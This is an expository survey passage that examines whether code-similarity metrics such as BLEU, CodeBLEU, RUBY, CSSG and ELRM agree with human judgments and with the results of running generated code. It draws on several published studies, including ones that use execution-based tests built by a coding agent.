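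Horwitz, Prins and Reps proved in *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs* that two programs are equivalent if their program dependence graphs are isomorphic, meaning that the nodes and edges correspond exactly. Data-flow match does not guarantee equivalence. Equivalent programs can also have different dependence graphs, as R and V2 do.

A program might run `if p: x = 1`, then `if q: x = 2`, and then print `x`. If `p` and `q` are both true, swapping the two `if` statements changes the output from 2 to 1, but the control and data edges stay the same. Horwitz and Reps therefore include another kind of edge in the definition, which records which of two such assignments comes first.

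*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* uses program dependence graphs in a metric called RUBY, which the paper tested on methods translated from Java to C#. RUBY counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions of nodes and edges that turn one graph into the other:

$$1-\frac{\text{graph edit distance}}{\text{total nodes and edges in both graphs}}$$

Exact graph edit distance takes too long to compute for large graphs, so RUBY approximates it. In one of the paper's examples, the reference loops over the items of a list directly and the translation loops over their positions. The translation's BLEU score is only 0.4, but the two dependence graphs are equivalent according to the paper.

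Faulty translations often don't yield a graph. RUBY then falls back on tree edit distance, and if there is no usable tree either, on the number of token edits. The paper's counts for 375 methods per translation system imply this division:

| System | Graph | Tree | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| lpSMT | 75 | 48 | 252 |
| GNMT | 128 | 27 | 220 |
| mppSMT | 239 | 53 | 83 |

RUBY agreed with a developer's ratings better than BLEU did, but for two of the three systems, most of its scores came from comparing only text. Because of this fallback to text, two scores of 0.8 may measure different things. RUBY would probably need the fallback less often for current language models, because they make fewer syntax errors than these older systems.

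*CSSG* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a newer metric on the same kind of graph. It adds edges from function calls to the functions called, and labels nodes by the type of operation, variable or constant. Two function nodes can match only if the functions have the same name, so renaming a function lowers the score again.

They tested CSSG on programming-contest problems, with 7,043 to 10,647 sets of three programs per language. Each set had two correct solutions and one incorrect solution to the same problem. A useful metric should give a higher score to the two correct solutions than to a correct and an incorrect one. The table gives the difference between the average scores, divided by their standard deviation:

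| | BLEU | CodeBLEU | TSED | CSSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Python | 0.027 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Java | −0.028 | 0.018 | −0.020 | 0.046 |

CSSG has the largest effect size in every language, but it barely beats TSED in Python, so the dependence graph adds almost nothing there to a comparison of syntax trees. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, and CSSG averages 0.161. If the scores were normally distributed, that average would correspond to an AUC of about 0.55.

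## CodeBLEU as a whole, and how well it agrees with programmers

CodeBLEU is a weighted average of BLEU, the keyword-weighted n-gram match, AST match and data-flow match:

$$\mathrm{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{BLEU}+\beta\cdot\mathrm{BLEU}_{\mathrm{weight}}+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Match}_{\mathrm{ast}}+\delta\cdot\mathrm{Match}_{\mathrm{df}}$$

Ren and colleagues weighted CodeBLEU's four components equally, at 0.25 each, for their main results, but they recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which give syntax and data flow 80% of the total. Many users probably still get equal weights, because the codebleu package's PyPI page lists 0.25 each as the default.

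Researchers adopted CodeBLEU quickly. Dristi and Dwyer searched for papers from 2021 to 2025 that used any of four code metrics in an evaluation, and manually excluded papers that only mentioned a metric. They found 93 papers that used CodeBLEU, more than used CrystalBLEU or either of the two neural metrics.

### What the weights can change

These are the scores of the four summing programs against R, with every symbol as a separate token and the keyword-weighted score as the software computes it:

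| | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | AST match | Data-flow match | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 (wrong, returns `x`) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| V3 (wrong, subtracts) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| V1 (correct, renamed) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| V2 (correct, uses `sum`) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

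With equal weights, the program that subtracts gets 0.93 and the correct program with new names gets 0.55. The recommended weights shrink that gap from 0.38 to 0.15, but they also move V3 to the top of the table.

No other non-negative weights would rank V1 above V3. They have the same AST match and data-flow match, and V3 has higher token scores, so V1 can at best tie, and only if both token scores have zero weight. V1 can overtake V4 if the weight on data flow is more than about 7.7 times the combined weight on the two token scores. V2 scores below both wrong programs on every component, so no non-negative weights can rank it above either. The AUC on these four programs is 0 with either set of weights and can't exceed 0.38 with any other non-negative weights.

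CodeBLEU does better on the two worked examples from Ren and colleagues, a program with several errors and a correct one that only renames a variable. BLEU hardly distinguishes the broken program (75.43) from the correct one (75.71). CodeBLEU with equal weights gives them 69.73 and 88.04, and with the recommended weights they would get 66.5 and 95.2. (A caption in the paper gives 83.97 instead of 88.04 for the second example.) The average works here because the broken program's errors change its tree and its data-flow links, whereas V3's error changes neither.

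### The original validation

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing Java methods from a description, translating Java to C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. For each task they took three or four systems and computed their scores on 500 test inputs. One of the four translation "systems" was a group of human programmers. Ten judges who knew Java and C# then rated the outputs for 50 of the inputs on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The paper reports the Pearson correlation between the systems' metric scores and their average ratings:

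| | Text to code (4 systems) | Translation (4 systems) | Bug fixing (3 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| AST match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data-flow match alone | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

Each of these high correlations is computed from only three or four points. With four points, a correlation must reach about 0.950 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. With three points it must reach about 0.997, and CodeBLEU's correlation on bug fixing falls short of that. Showing that CodeBLEU beats BLEU takes more than a correlation that differs from zero, and four systems are far too few to separate 0.977 from 0.967.

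The systems' individual scores in the paper weaken the comparison further. On all three tasks, BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU rank the systems in the same order as the judges, so every rank correlation is 1. The metrics differ only in how evenly they space the systems' scores.

One of the correlations doesn't follow from those scores either. On bug fixing, the three systems have BLEU scores of 90.35, 91.40 and 92.80 and ratings of 1.378, 1.545 and 2.022. The Pearson correlation between the two is 0.982, but the paper prints 0.923. The other eight correlations for BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU come out within 0.002 of the printed values. Either a score or the correlation must be a misprint. If the correlation is wrong, BLEU did slightly better than CodeBLEU on this task, and the paper's largest reported improvement over BLEU disappears.

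Taken at face value, the table gives little reason to average four components. Data-flow match alone had a higher correlation than equal-weight CodeBLEU on all three tasks, and AST match alone did on two. The recommended weights were the most extreme of seven combinations tried on the same systems and ratings, with no separate data to check the choice. For bug fixing, weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 gave a higher correlation (0.984) than the recommended weights, which suggests that the best weights depend on the task.

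The bug-fixing results also show that an absolute score means little. All three systems had BLEU scores above 90 and CodeBLEU scores above 80, yet none had an average rating above 2.1 out of 5. A buggy function is usually almost identical to its repaired version, so a system that changes nothing, or changes the wrong line, still scores very high. Exact match gives no credit for the unchanged part, which probably explains its correlation of 0.999 with the ratings. In translation, a system with a BLEU score of 44.53 got a rating of 3.25. Pooled across all 11 systems, the correlation between CodeBLEU and the ratings is 0.16.

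Ren and colleagues also split the 500 test inputs into 20 blocks of 25 and computed CodeBLEU for each block. The differences between neighbouring systems were consistent across blocks, with t-statistics from 2.1 to 38. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of test inputs, but this consistency is not evidence that a higher score means better code.

### From whole systems to single programs

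Averaging over many programs cancels out much of a metric's error, so a metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable on any one program. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* tested this a year before CodeBLEU appeared. It used 34,209 pairs of matching methods from nine projects that developers had ported by hand from Java to C#. For each translation system, a developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages rated 375 translated methods from 0 to 4. A 4 meant the translation did the same thing as the hand-written version, a 3 meant it was wrong but worth fixing, and a 0 meant it was useless.

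The Spearman correlations between the ratings and the scores of single methods were much lower than those in the CodeBLEU paper:

| System | BLEU | Text edits | Tree edits | Graph edits | RUBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.927 | 0.764 |
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.820 | 0.910 | 0.815 |

BLEU averages 0.583, and RUBY, which falls back on trees or text if there is no graph, averages 0.775. The scores in the columns for tree and graph edits are even higher, but they cover only the methods for which the software could build a tree or a graph. The missing methods are mostly badly broken translations, so the columns compare the metrics on different programs.

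Two counterexamples in the paper explain part of BLEU's low correlation. One is a translated constructor with an opening brace in the middle of its argument list. It doesn't compile, but its BLEU score is 0.673. The other is a version of mppSMT's translations with phrases reordered in ways that n-gram matching doesn't detect. Both versions have the same average BLEU score, but the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for the original translations and 0.62 for the reordered ones.

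The evidence is limited because one person gave all 2,250 ratings, at about 72 seconds each, and we don't know how closely a second developer would have agreed. Some of BLEU's errors also came from splitting at white space, which made `IsSimilar(` one token in the translation and two in the reference. A better tokeniser would have fixed those errors without syntax trees or data-flow graphs.

### How many points make a difference

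Papers often call one model better than another because it scores a point or two higher. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues tested how large the difference has to be before programmers agree that the model is better. They compared BLEU, CodeBLEU, RUBY, the character-based metric ChrF, and two metrics from language processing, ROUGE-L and METEOR. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts. METEOR matches single words and subtracts points if the matches are scattered.

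Their first dataset was CoNaLa, with its Python one-liners. Sixteen programmers graded five models' answers from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Each answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The task in the second dataset is to write Python classes that describe cards from the game Hearthstone. Four people graded two models' answers for 66 cards.

These are some of the average scores on CoNaLa, with the grades converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

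| | Baseline | TranX | TranX, more training | TranX, reranked | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 |
| RUBY | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| ChrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 |

The programmers' grades rise by 31 points from the baseline to the reranked model, while CodeBLEU rises by 3.4. BLEU rates Codex level with the reranked model, although the programmers graded Codex 20 points higher. Across the five models, the Pearson correlation with the grades is 0.85 for BLEU, 0.89 for CodeBLEU and 0.995 for ChrF. ChrF therefore agrees with the programmers considerably better than CodeBLEU does, even though it uses no information about programming languages. The CodeBLEU paper reports the same kind of calculation with one fewer system.

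Five models make only ten pairs, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created *synthetic models* from the graded answers. They took one model's answers and replaced the worst 1% to 30% with the best available answers to the same problems, or did the reverse to make the model worse. This produced a total of 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone, without any new grading. For each pair of models, they redrew the test set 1,000 times, with repeats, and called a difference significant if the same model won at least 95% of the time. They did this separately for each metric and for the grades, then counted how often the two verdicts differed:

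| | CoNaLa, all pairs | CoNaLa, significant gaps of 5 to 10 points | Hearthstone, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 8.5% | 2.8% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 3.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 9.3% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 5.8% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 12.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 4.7% | 33.6% |

"Out of the BLEU" recommends ignoring differences of less than five points on CoNaLa and less than two on Hearthstone, and using ChrF as the standard metric. ChrF did best on CoNaLa and came second to ROUGE-L on Hearthstone. The thresholds are minimums, since about a quarter of BLEU's significant differences of more than two points on Hearthstone still did not match the graders' judgments.

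Most of CodeBLEU's many disagreements with the graders are differences that it misses. On Hearthstone, it found no significant difference in 356 of 435 pairs, but the graders found a significant difference in three quarters of those. CodeBLEU did find a significant difference in the other 79 pairs, and it disagreed with the graders in only about 5 of them. A clear gap in CodeBLEU scores is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the overall disagreement figure suggests, but a small gap is poor evidence that two models are equally good.

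This study is broader than the earlier ones but has its own weaknesses. The synthetic models share most of their answers, so thousands of pairs carry much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. All the code is Python. One-liners have small trees and often no links between variables, which puts CodeBLEU and RUBY at a disadvantage. The Hearthstone classes follow such a rigid template that any two look alike. Evtikhiev and colleagues also wrote their own versions of CodeBLEU and RUBY, with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for CodeBLEU, so the figures may not apply to the common package. They had too few grades per answer to assess the metrics on single programs.

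### Code that fails its tests but saves work

The best argument for similarity metrics is probably that a program close to a correct solution should need few changes, so a programmer may find it useful even if it is wrong. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* with 49 professional programmers from a large technology company. Each programmer saw HumanEval problems together with the reference solution and a program from one of five models. They judged whether the two programs were equivalent, how useful the model's program would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

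After excluding three participants, Dibia and colleagues had ratings for 290 programs. All but two of the 77 programs that passed their tests were rated at least "somewhat useful" on average, as were 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed. One failing program, which counted even and odd digits, lacked only a call that removes the minus sign from negative numbers. Perceived usefulness had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with perceived ease of correction and 0.87 with perceived accuracy.

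Automatic scores agreed less well with usefulness. Passing the tests had a correlation of about 0.62 with it, *edit similarity* had 0.48, and BLEU had 0.36. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits between two programs to the length of the longer one. Passing the tests also predicted perceived effort better than edit similarity did (0.62 against 0.48). Edit similarity counts the changes needed to reach the reference, but a programmer who repairs a program only has to make it work.

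Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than either alone:

$$\mathrm{Combined}=\min(1,\ \mathrm{Pass}+\mathrm{EditSimilarity})$$

Pass is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A correct program therefore gets full marks however it is written, and a failing program gets partial credit for being close to the reference. The score's correlation with usefulness was 0.70. Among the summing programs, V1 and V2 would get 1, while V3 and V4, each one character away from R, would get 0.98. This order is sensible, and the high scores for V3 and V4 fit how easy they are to fix.

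Dibia and colleagues didn't test CodeBLEU. They deliberately chose many problems where tests and edit similarity disagreed, so an ordinary sample would give different correlations. Programmers estimated the repair effort after seeing the reference solution, and nobody timed an actual repair.

*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* examined CodeBERTScore, the neural metric from Zhou and colleagues, on the output of ten models. The metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with "editing effort" but only 0.16 with passing the tests. "Editing effort" in this paper is the edit similarity formula from Dibia and colleagues, and no programmer edited or rated anything, so the 0.72 is evidence that a neural similarity score largely agrees with a character-based one. The character-based score had only a moderate correlation with the effort that programmers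 expected.

The paper does show that CodeBERTScore has one advantage over BLEU, which is that renaming variables changes the score little. Replacing the candidates' variable names with generic ones lowered the average CodeBERTScore only from 0.879 to 0.847. Renaming the variables in both programs raised it to 0.904.

### Short fragments and a proposed repair

CodeBLEU is poorly suited to scoring repairs to security flaws, which often change a single line. Cheng and Yang (2025), in *CFCEval*, criticise it for splitting code at white space and for relying on trees and data flow that short fragments don't provide in usable form. They also object that a single reference rarely covers all valid repairs, which may differ in details as trivial as the wording of an error message.

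One of their examples compares two versions of this line, the first with double quotation marks around `add` and the second with single ones:

`if action == "add" and form.is_submitted():`

The two lines do the same thing in Python, but their CodeBLEU score is 62.87 out of 100.

Cheng and Yang's replacement, ELRM (Element-Level Relevance Metric), first splits code into names, operators and brackets. It keeps BLEU and the keyword-weighted score but drops AST match and data-flow match. In their place, it computes a second BLEU score on the sequence of keywords and operators alone, and a similarity score for the text inside quotation marks. The weights in the worked examples are 0.10 for BLEU, 0.05 for the keyword-weighted score, 0.80 for keywords and operators, and 0.05 for quoted text. The pair with different quotation marks scores 94.95 under ELRM.

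Two annotators rated repairs by four coding tools from 1 to 5, and they agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with their average rating:

| Tool | Repairs | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ELRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 97 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| GitHub Copilot | 97 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
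| CodeGeeX | 77 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeekCoder | 91 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

CodeBLEU did no better than BLEU for any of the four tools, which fits the criticism that syntax trees and data flow help little on short fragments. ELRM's advantage is large, though Cheng and Yang tested it on the benchmark they built for it.

Much of that advantage may come from the tokeniser. In a smaller test on 20 vulnerabilities, with three OpenAI models as judges, ordinary BLEU had a correlation of −0.173 with the judges' scores and CodeBLEU had 0.461. BLEU with the new tokeniser reached 0.804, and the full ELRM reached 0.816. The tokeniser accounted for nearly all of the gain over ordinary BLEU, and ELRM's other components added 0.012.

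ELRM also has flaws. If brackets and colons count as operators, as they do in Cheng and Yang's examples, V1, the renamed program, scores 0.81 against R and V3, which subtracts, scores 0.78, a rare case where the renamed program scores higher. But V4, which returns the wrong variable, scores 0.94 because it has exactly the same keywords and operators as R, while V2 scores only 0.23. Even an exact copy of R would score only 0.95, because the score for quoted text is 0 when neither program contains any.

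### Why published scores are hard to compare

A paper that reports "CodeBLEU = 0.55" without further details leaves several choices open. Take the add/sum pair from the codebleu documentation, two correct functions with different names. Its score depends on the weights and on which version of the keyword-weighted score the software uses:

| | Equal weights | Recommended weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword score over four n-gram lengths, as in the software | 0.55 | 0.82 |
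| Keyword score over single tokens, as in the paper | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Any of the four numbers could arguably be called the pair's CodeBLEU. They differ by up to 0.34, while the thresholds from Evtikhiev and colleagues are 0.02 and 0.05 on the same scale.

The tokeniser affects the two token scores, and the parser affects the other two. According to PyPI, a recent release of the codebleu package needs version 0.26.1 or a later 0.26 release of the tree-sitter parser, along with specified versions of the language grammars. It no longer runs on Python versions before 3.11. Reproducing an older score with this release therefore means using a different parser version and possibly a different grammar.

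Changing the grammar can change the AST match score, even when both programs are parsed with the same one. R has 12 subtrees, two of which exist only because the grammar wraps each assignment in an extra statement node. Replacing `return s` with `return 0` breaks four subtrees, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. Without the extra nodes, R would have ten subtrees and the same edit would score 6/10, or 0.60.

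Scores for different programming languages aren't on a common scale either, since each language has its own grammar, keyword list and rules for extracting data flow. According to PyPI, an early release of the package handled only Python, C# and Java, and later releases added C, C++, JavaScript and PHP. The original validation covered only Java and C# output, so the correlations of 0.97 and above apply only to those two languages.

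Post's remedy for BLEU was a standard program that prints its settings with every score. A paper that uses CodeBLEU can do much the same by naming the package version, tokeniser, parser and weights. If it also reports the four component scores separately, readers can apply their own weights. Evtikhiev and colleagues also ask developers to publish their models' outputs, because average scores alone are not enough to test whether a small difference between two models is significant.

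## Do the scores predict whether generated code works?

If BLEU and CodeBLEU could predict whether a program works, researchers could save themselves much of the effort of running it. The argument that they can goes like this:

1. Correct programs resemble the reference.
2. Incorrect programs resemble it less.
3. So the higher a program's score, the more likely it is to be correct.

The variants of R contradict this, but they are constructed examples. Programs that models wrote in ordinary use provide a fairer check.

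### Early findings

In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), Lachaux, Rozière and colleagues tested TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. Only 3.1% of its translations from C++ to Java were identical to the reference, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs. BLEU was also a poor predictor of the share of translations that worked, so they used that share as their main measure.

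*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large set of programming problems with tests. BLEU scores rose as the problems got harder, although the models solved fewer of them.

Also in 2021, Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong answers to four HumanEval problems. The two distributions overlapped, and wrong answers often outscored right ones. Plotting each problem separately avoided the distortion that pooling easy and hard problems can cause, as the APPS result shows.

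### Correct programs that look different

Meeus and colleagues collected many pairs of functions that do the same thing in different ways. They gave the language model OLMo 3 32B the first line of a function from its training data, along with up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, and compared what it wrote with the original. They repeated this with an earlier version of the model, from before the training stage that included these functions.

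One of the originals calculates a price for four payment methods by looking up the result in a dictionary. The later model wrote a chain of `if` and `elif` branches with the same four rates. The earlier model wrote a similar chain with some of the rates wrong. These are the scores against the original:

| | Inputs with the same result | BLEU | AST match | Data-flow match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
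| Later model | 100% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Earlier model | 20% | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The equivalent function scores low on every metric, and its data-flow match is no better than the wrong function's. BLEU ranks the two correctly, but this may be because of their documentation strings, which don't affect whether the code works. The later model wrote one much like the original's, and the earlier model wrote none.

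To measure memorisation, Meeus and colleagues looked for functions whose behaviour only the later model reproduced. They treated a BLEU score of 0.75 or more as a near copy. Of the functions they flagged by running the code, 92.2% scored below that threshold, so BLEU alone would have missed them. A lower threshold would have missed fewer, but it would also have accepted more functions that behave differently.

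### Broken programs that look right

Near copies were unreliable too. In the same study, 66.9% of the functions that BLEU flagged weren't functionally equivalent to the original. One original function fetches book ratings from Goodreads. The model reproduced it almost word for word, but put a variable name where the original contains the access key itself. BLEU was 0.88 and data-flow match was 1, but the two functions' outputs differed on every tested input, so their functional similarity was 0. That score is harsh, since a programmer could fix the error in seconds, but the copy does send a different request.

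Small mistakes with large effects are especially common in code that controls hardware. In *PCEVAL*, Song, Lee and Jeon (2026) asked models to program Arduino boards, small computers that operate lights, buzzers and sensors, and ran the programs in a simulator. They suggest that failing programs can score about as high as working ones because of errors such as wrong pin numbers. If a light is connected to pin 13, a program that switches on pin 12 leaves it dark, but the wrong number normally affects neither AST match nor data-flow match.

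The scores can also miss errors in code translated between languages. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a C++ function that checks whether an entire text has the form of an identifier, such as `AB1234`. A model translated it into Java with the method `find()`, which also accepts longer texts that merely contain an identifier. Changing `find()` to `matches()` would fix the translation, but AST match and data-flow match would both score the two versions as identical.

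A program can even score well without compiling. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to write concurrent Java programs, in which several threads of execution run at the same time. Mistral 7B solved only 3 of the 115 problems, and 103 of its programs didn't compile. Its average CodeBLEU was still 0.50, slightly above the average for all 23 models. Huang and colleagues used only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU, neither of which requires valid code, because they wanted to measure logic rather than wording.

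### How far apart the scores are

Even though its assumptions can fail, a metric might still be useful if correct programs usually score much higher than incorrect ones. In PCEval, working code had a higher average CodeBLEU than failing code for all 11 models on both tasks. One task gave the model a list of connections between components, and the other gave it the full layout of wires on a breadboard, a plastic board on which beginners build circuits. The gap averaged about 0.08 and ranged from 0.01 (0.53 against 0.52, for GPT-4.1 with the list of connections) to 0.22 (0.56 against 0.34, for Gemma 3 with the breadboard layout).

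Some of this gap may reflect project difficulty rather than the metric's ability to recognise correct code. PCEval's 50 projects range from sounding a buzzer to building systems with many components, and the reference programs average 14 lines at the easiest level and 27 at the hardest. Models succeed more often on the easy projects. If short, simple programs also tend to resemble their references more, working code will score higher on average even if the metric can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same project.

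The CONCUR results show how much the scores overlap. Huang and colleagues checked programs for errors with Java Pathfinder, a tool that explores the different orders in which threads can run, up to a limit on time and depth. Checking different orders matters because a concurrent program may work many times and then fail when two threads change the same value at once. A program passed if it compiled, used more than one thread and had no detected errors such as deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever.

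The programs that passed had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536. Failing programs had a lower median, but the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. Huang and colleagues also point out that passing programs scored barely higher on average than all programs together. That comparison understates the difference between passing and failing programs, because the 2,645 programs in the full set include the 829 that passed.

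Java Pathfinder checks for execution errors, not correct results, so some of the programs that passed were wrong. The researchers inspected 115 of the passing programs by hand and confirmed that 106 were correct. Four of the other nine sent incorrect values between threads.

In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) chose a task that removes many of the usual reasons a text score fails. They generated 1,024 random C programs with Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, and compiled them into *assembly*, a readable form of the processor's instructions. LLM Compiler, a language model from Meta, translated the assembly into higher-level code that compilers use internally. The researchers then compiled that translation back into assembly and compared the result with the original assembly.

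Each Csmith program also computes a checksum, a number that depends on its intermediate values. If the original and the round-trip version produced different checksums, the translation had changed what the program does. This method needs no hand-written test cases, though random programs don't look much like code that people write.

Both texts in this comparison come from a compiler, so they contain no comments, personal layout or arbitrary choices of variable names. The scores still said little about correctness:

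| Original compiled | Metric | Average, correct | Average, incorrect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without optimisation | BLEU, single tokens only | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| With heavy optimisation | BLEU, single tokens only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The correlation is Pearson's, with a correct translation counted as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Without optimisation, the incorrect translations scored slightly higher on two of the three measures. This can happen when an instruction is mistranslated. For example, the processor instruction `lea` only calculates a memory address, but it may be translated as if it loaded the value stored there. The resulting program behaves differently, though its text is nearly the same as a correct translation's.

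Näumann and colleagues call the correlations negligible, which is fair for most of them but not for the last. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.35 here would correspond to an AUC of about 0.72. This exception is hard to interpret because CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow rules are written for languages such as Java and Python, and the paper doesn't explain how it applied them to assembly.

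### Ranking models and judging single programs

Averaging over many programs can help a weak metric. As a made-up example, suppose correct programs score 0.54 on average and incorrect ones 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. If the scores are normally distributed, a random correct program outscores a random incorrect one only 61% of the time.

Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems and model B solves 40%. Their expected average scores are then 0.524 and 0.516. The gap is only 0.008, but A gets the higher average about 72% of the time with 115 programs per model, and about 99% of the time with 2,000.

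Averaging can't remove an error that all of a model's programs share. If the way B structures code and names things happened to add 0.01 to each of its scores, B would average 0.526 and tend to rank first. A larger test set would make this wrong ranking more likely.

Both effects appear in the CONCUR results. Across the 23 models, the correlation between average CodeBLEU and the share of programs that passed is 0.72, which looks respectable. The four strongest models account for much of it, and without them the correlation is 0.45. Some of the individual comparisons are badly wrong:

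| | Programs that passed, of 115 | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 0.58 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 48 | 0.46 |
| Codestral 22B | 46 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33 | 0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | 4 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues name Mistral and Mixtral as models with moderate similarity scores and very low pass rates. Mixtral passed 29% of the time, though, so Zephyr is a better example alongside Mistral. Zephyr's similarity score was well above WizardCoder's, but it solved one twelfth as many problems.

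In PCEval, each model's working code scored higher on average than its failing code, but the metric was still unreliable for comparing models. The next table covers the task with the list of connections. The last column gives each model's overall average score, calculated from its success rate and its averages for working and failing code, assuming that the published averages cover every attempt.

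| | Success rate | CodeBLEU, working | CodeBLEU, failing | CodeBLEU, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 67.6% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 54.8% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 45.6% | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Mistral Small succeeded much less often than o3-mini but had a higher CodeBLEU score. GPT-4.1's failing programs scored higher than o3-mini's working ones, so no single threshold could separate working programs from failing ones for both models. Across all 11 models, the correlation between CodeBLEU and success on this task is only about 0.4.

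Research on source-code recovery, the reconstruction of a program's source from its compiled form, provides a larger test. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran eight recovery systems on 45,000 samples, which they made by compiling 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor with various compiler settings. They scored AST match and data-flow match separately and also recorded how often the recovered function compiled and behaved correctly:

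| | AST match | Data-flow match | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 0.37 | 0.52 | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | 0.41 | 0.55 | 35% |
| SK2Decompile | 0.45 | 0.53 | 33% |
| LLM4Decompile, from C-like code | 0.39 | 0.53 | 26% |
| DeGPT | 0.36 | 0.53 | 25% |
| SCCDEC | 0.24 | 0.39 | 7% |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 0.23 | 0.42 | 5% |
| Nova | 0.15 | 0.37 | 3% |

Across all eight systems, correct behaviour correlates with both AST match (0.78) and data-flow match (0.80). Both scores separate the three weak systems from the other five. Among those five, however, the correlation with AST match is slightly negative, and the data-flow scores differ by at most 0.03.

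Agent4Decompile and DeGPT are nearly tied on both scores, but Agent4Decompile produced working code more than twice as often. Both systems used the same language model in this test, so the difference comes from how they use it. DeGPT tidies up the output of a conventional recovery tool in one pass, while Agent4Decompile compiles and runs its output, then uses the model to fix the errors. These repairs make more programs work without making the code more similar to the original.

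### Functions tested by coding agents

The most detailed comparison of CodeBLEU's components with results from running code is the study by Meeus and colleagues. A coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, built a separate test for each function:

1. The agent read the original function and the file it came from, and designed ten inputs to reach its different branches. Its instructions were to do this before examining the generated functions.
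2. It supplied whatever the function needed, such as packages, files and objects. For databases and web services, it wrote stand-ins that returned plausible values and recorded how the function used them.
3. It ran the original and generated functions from identical starting conditions.
4. It compared everything an outsider could observe, including returned values, errors, printed text, changes to the inputs, files written and calls to the stand-ins.

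An input counted as a match only if all of these agreed, apart from tiny differences in decimal numbers. The researchers used a result only if the original ran without errors on at least eight inputs and the tests met the requirements for coverage and variety.

On the main set of 5,000 Python functions, generating inputs and running the original function gave a usable test for 2.2%. Having the same model write the missing definitions, with one chance to correct its mistakes, raised this to 12.8%. Using an agent raised it to 90.2%, or 4,510 functions.

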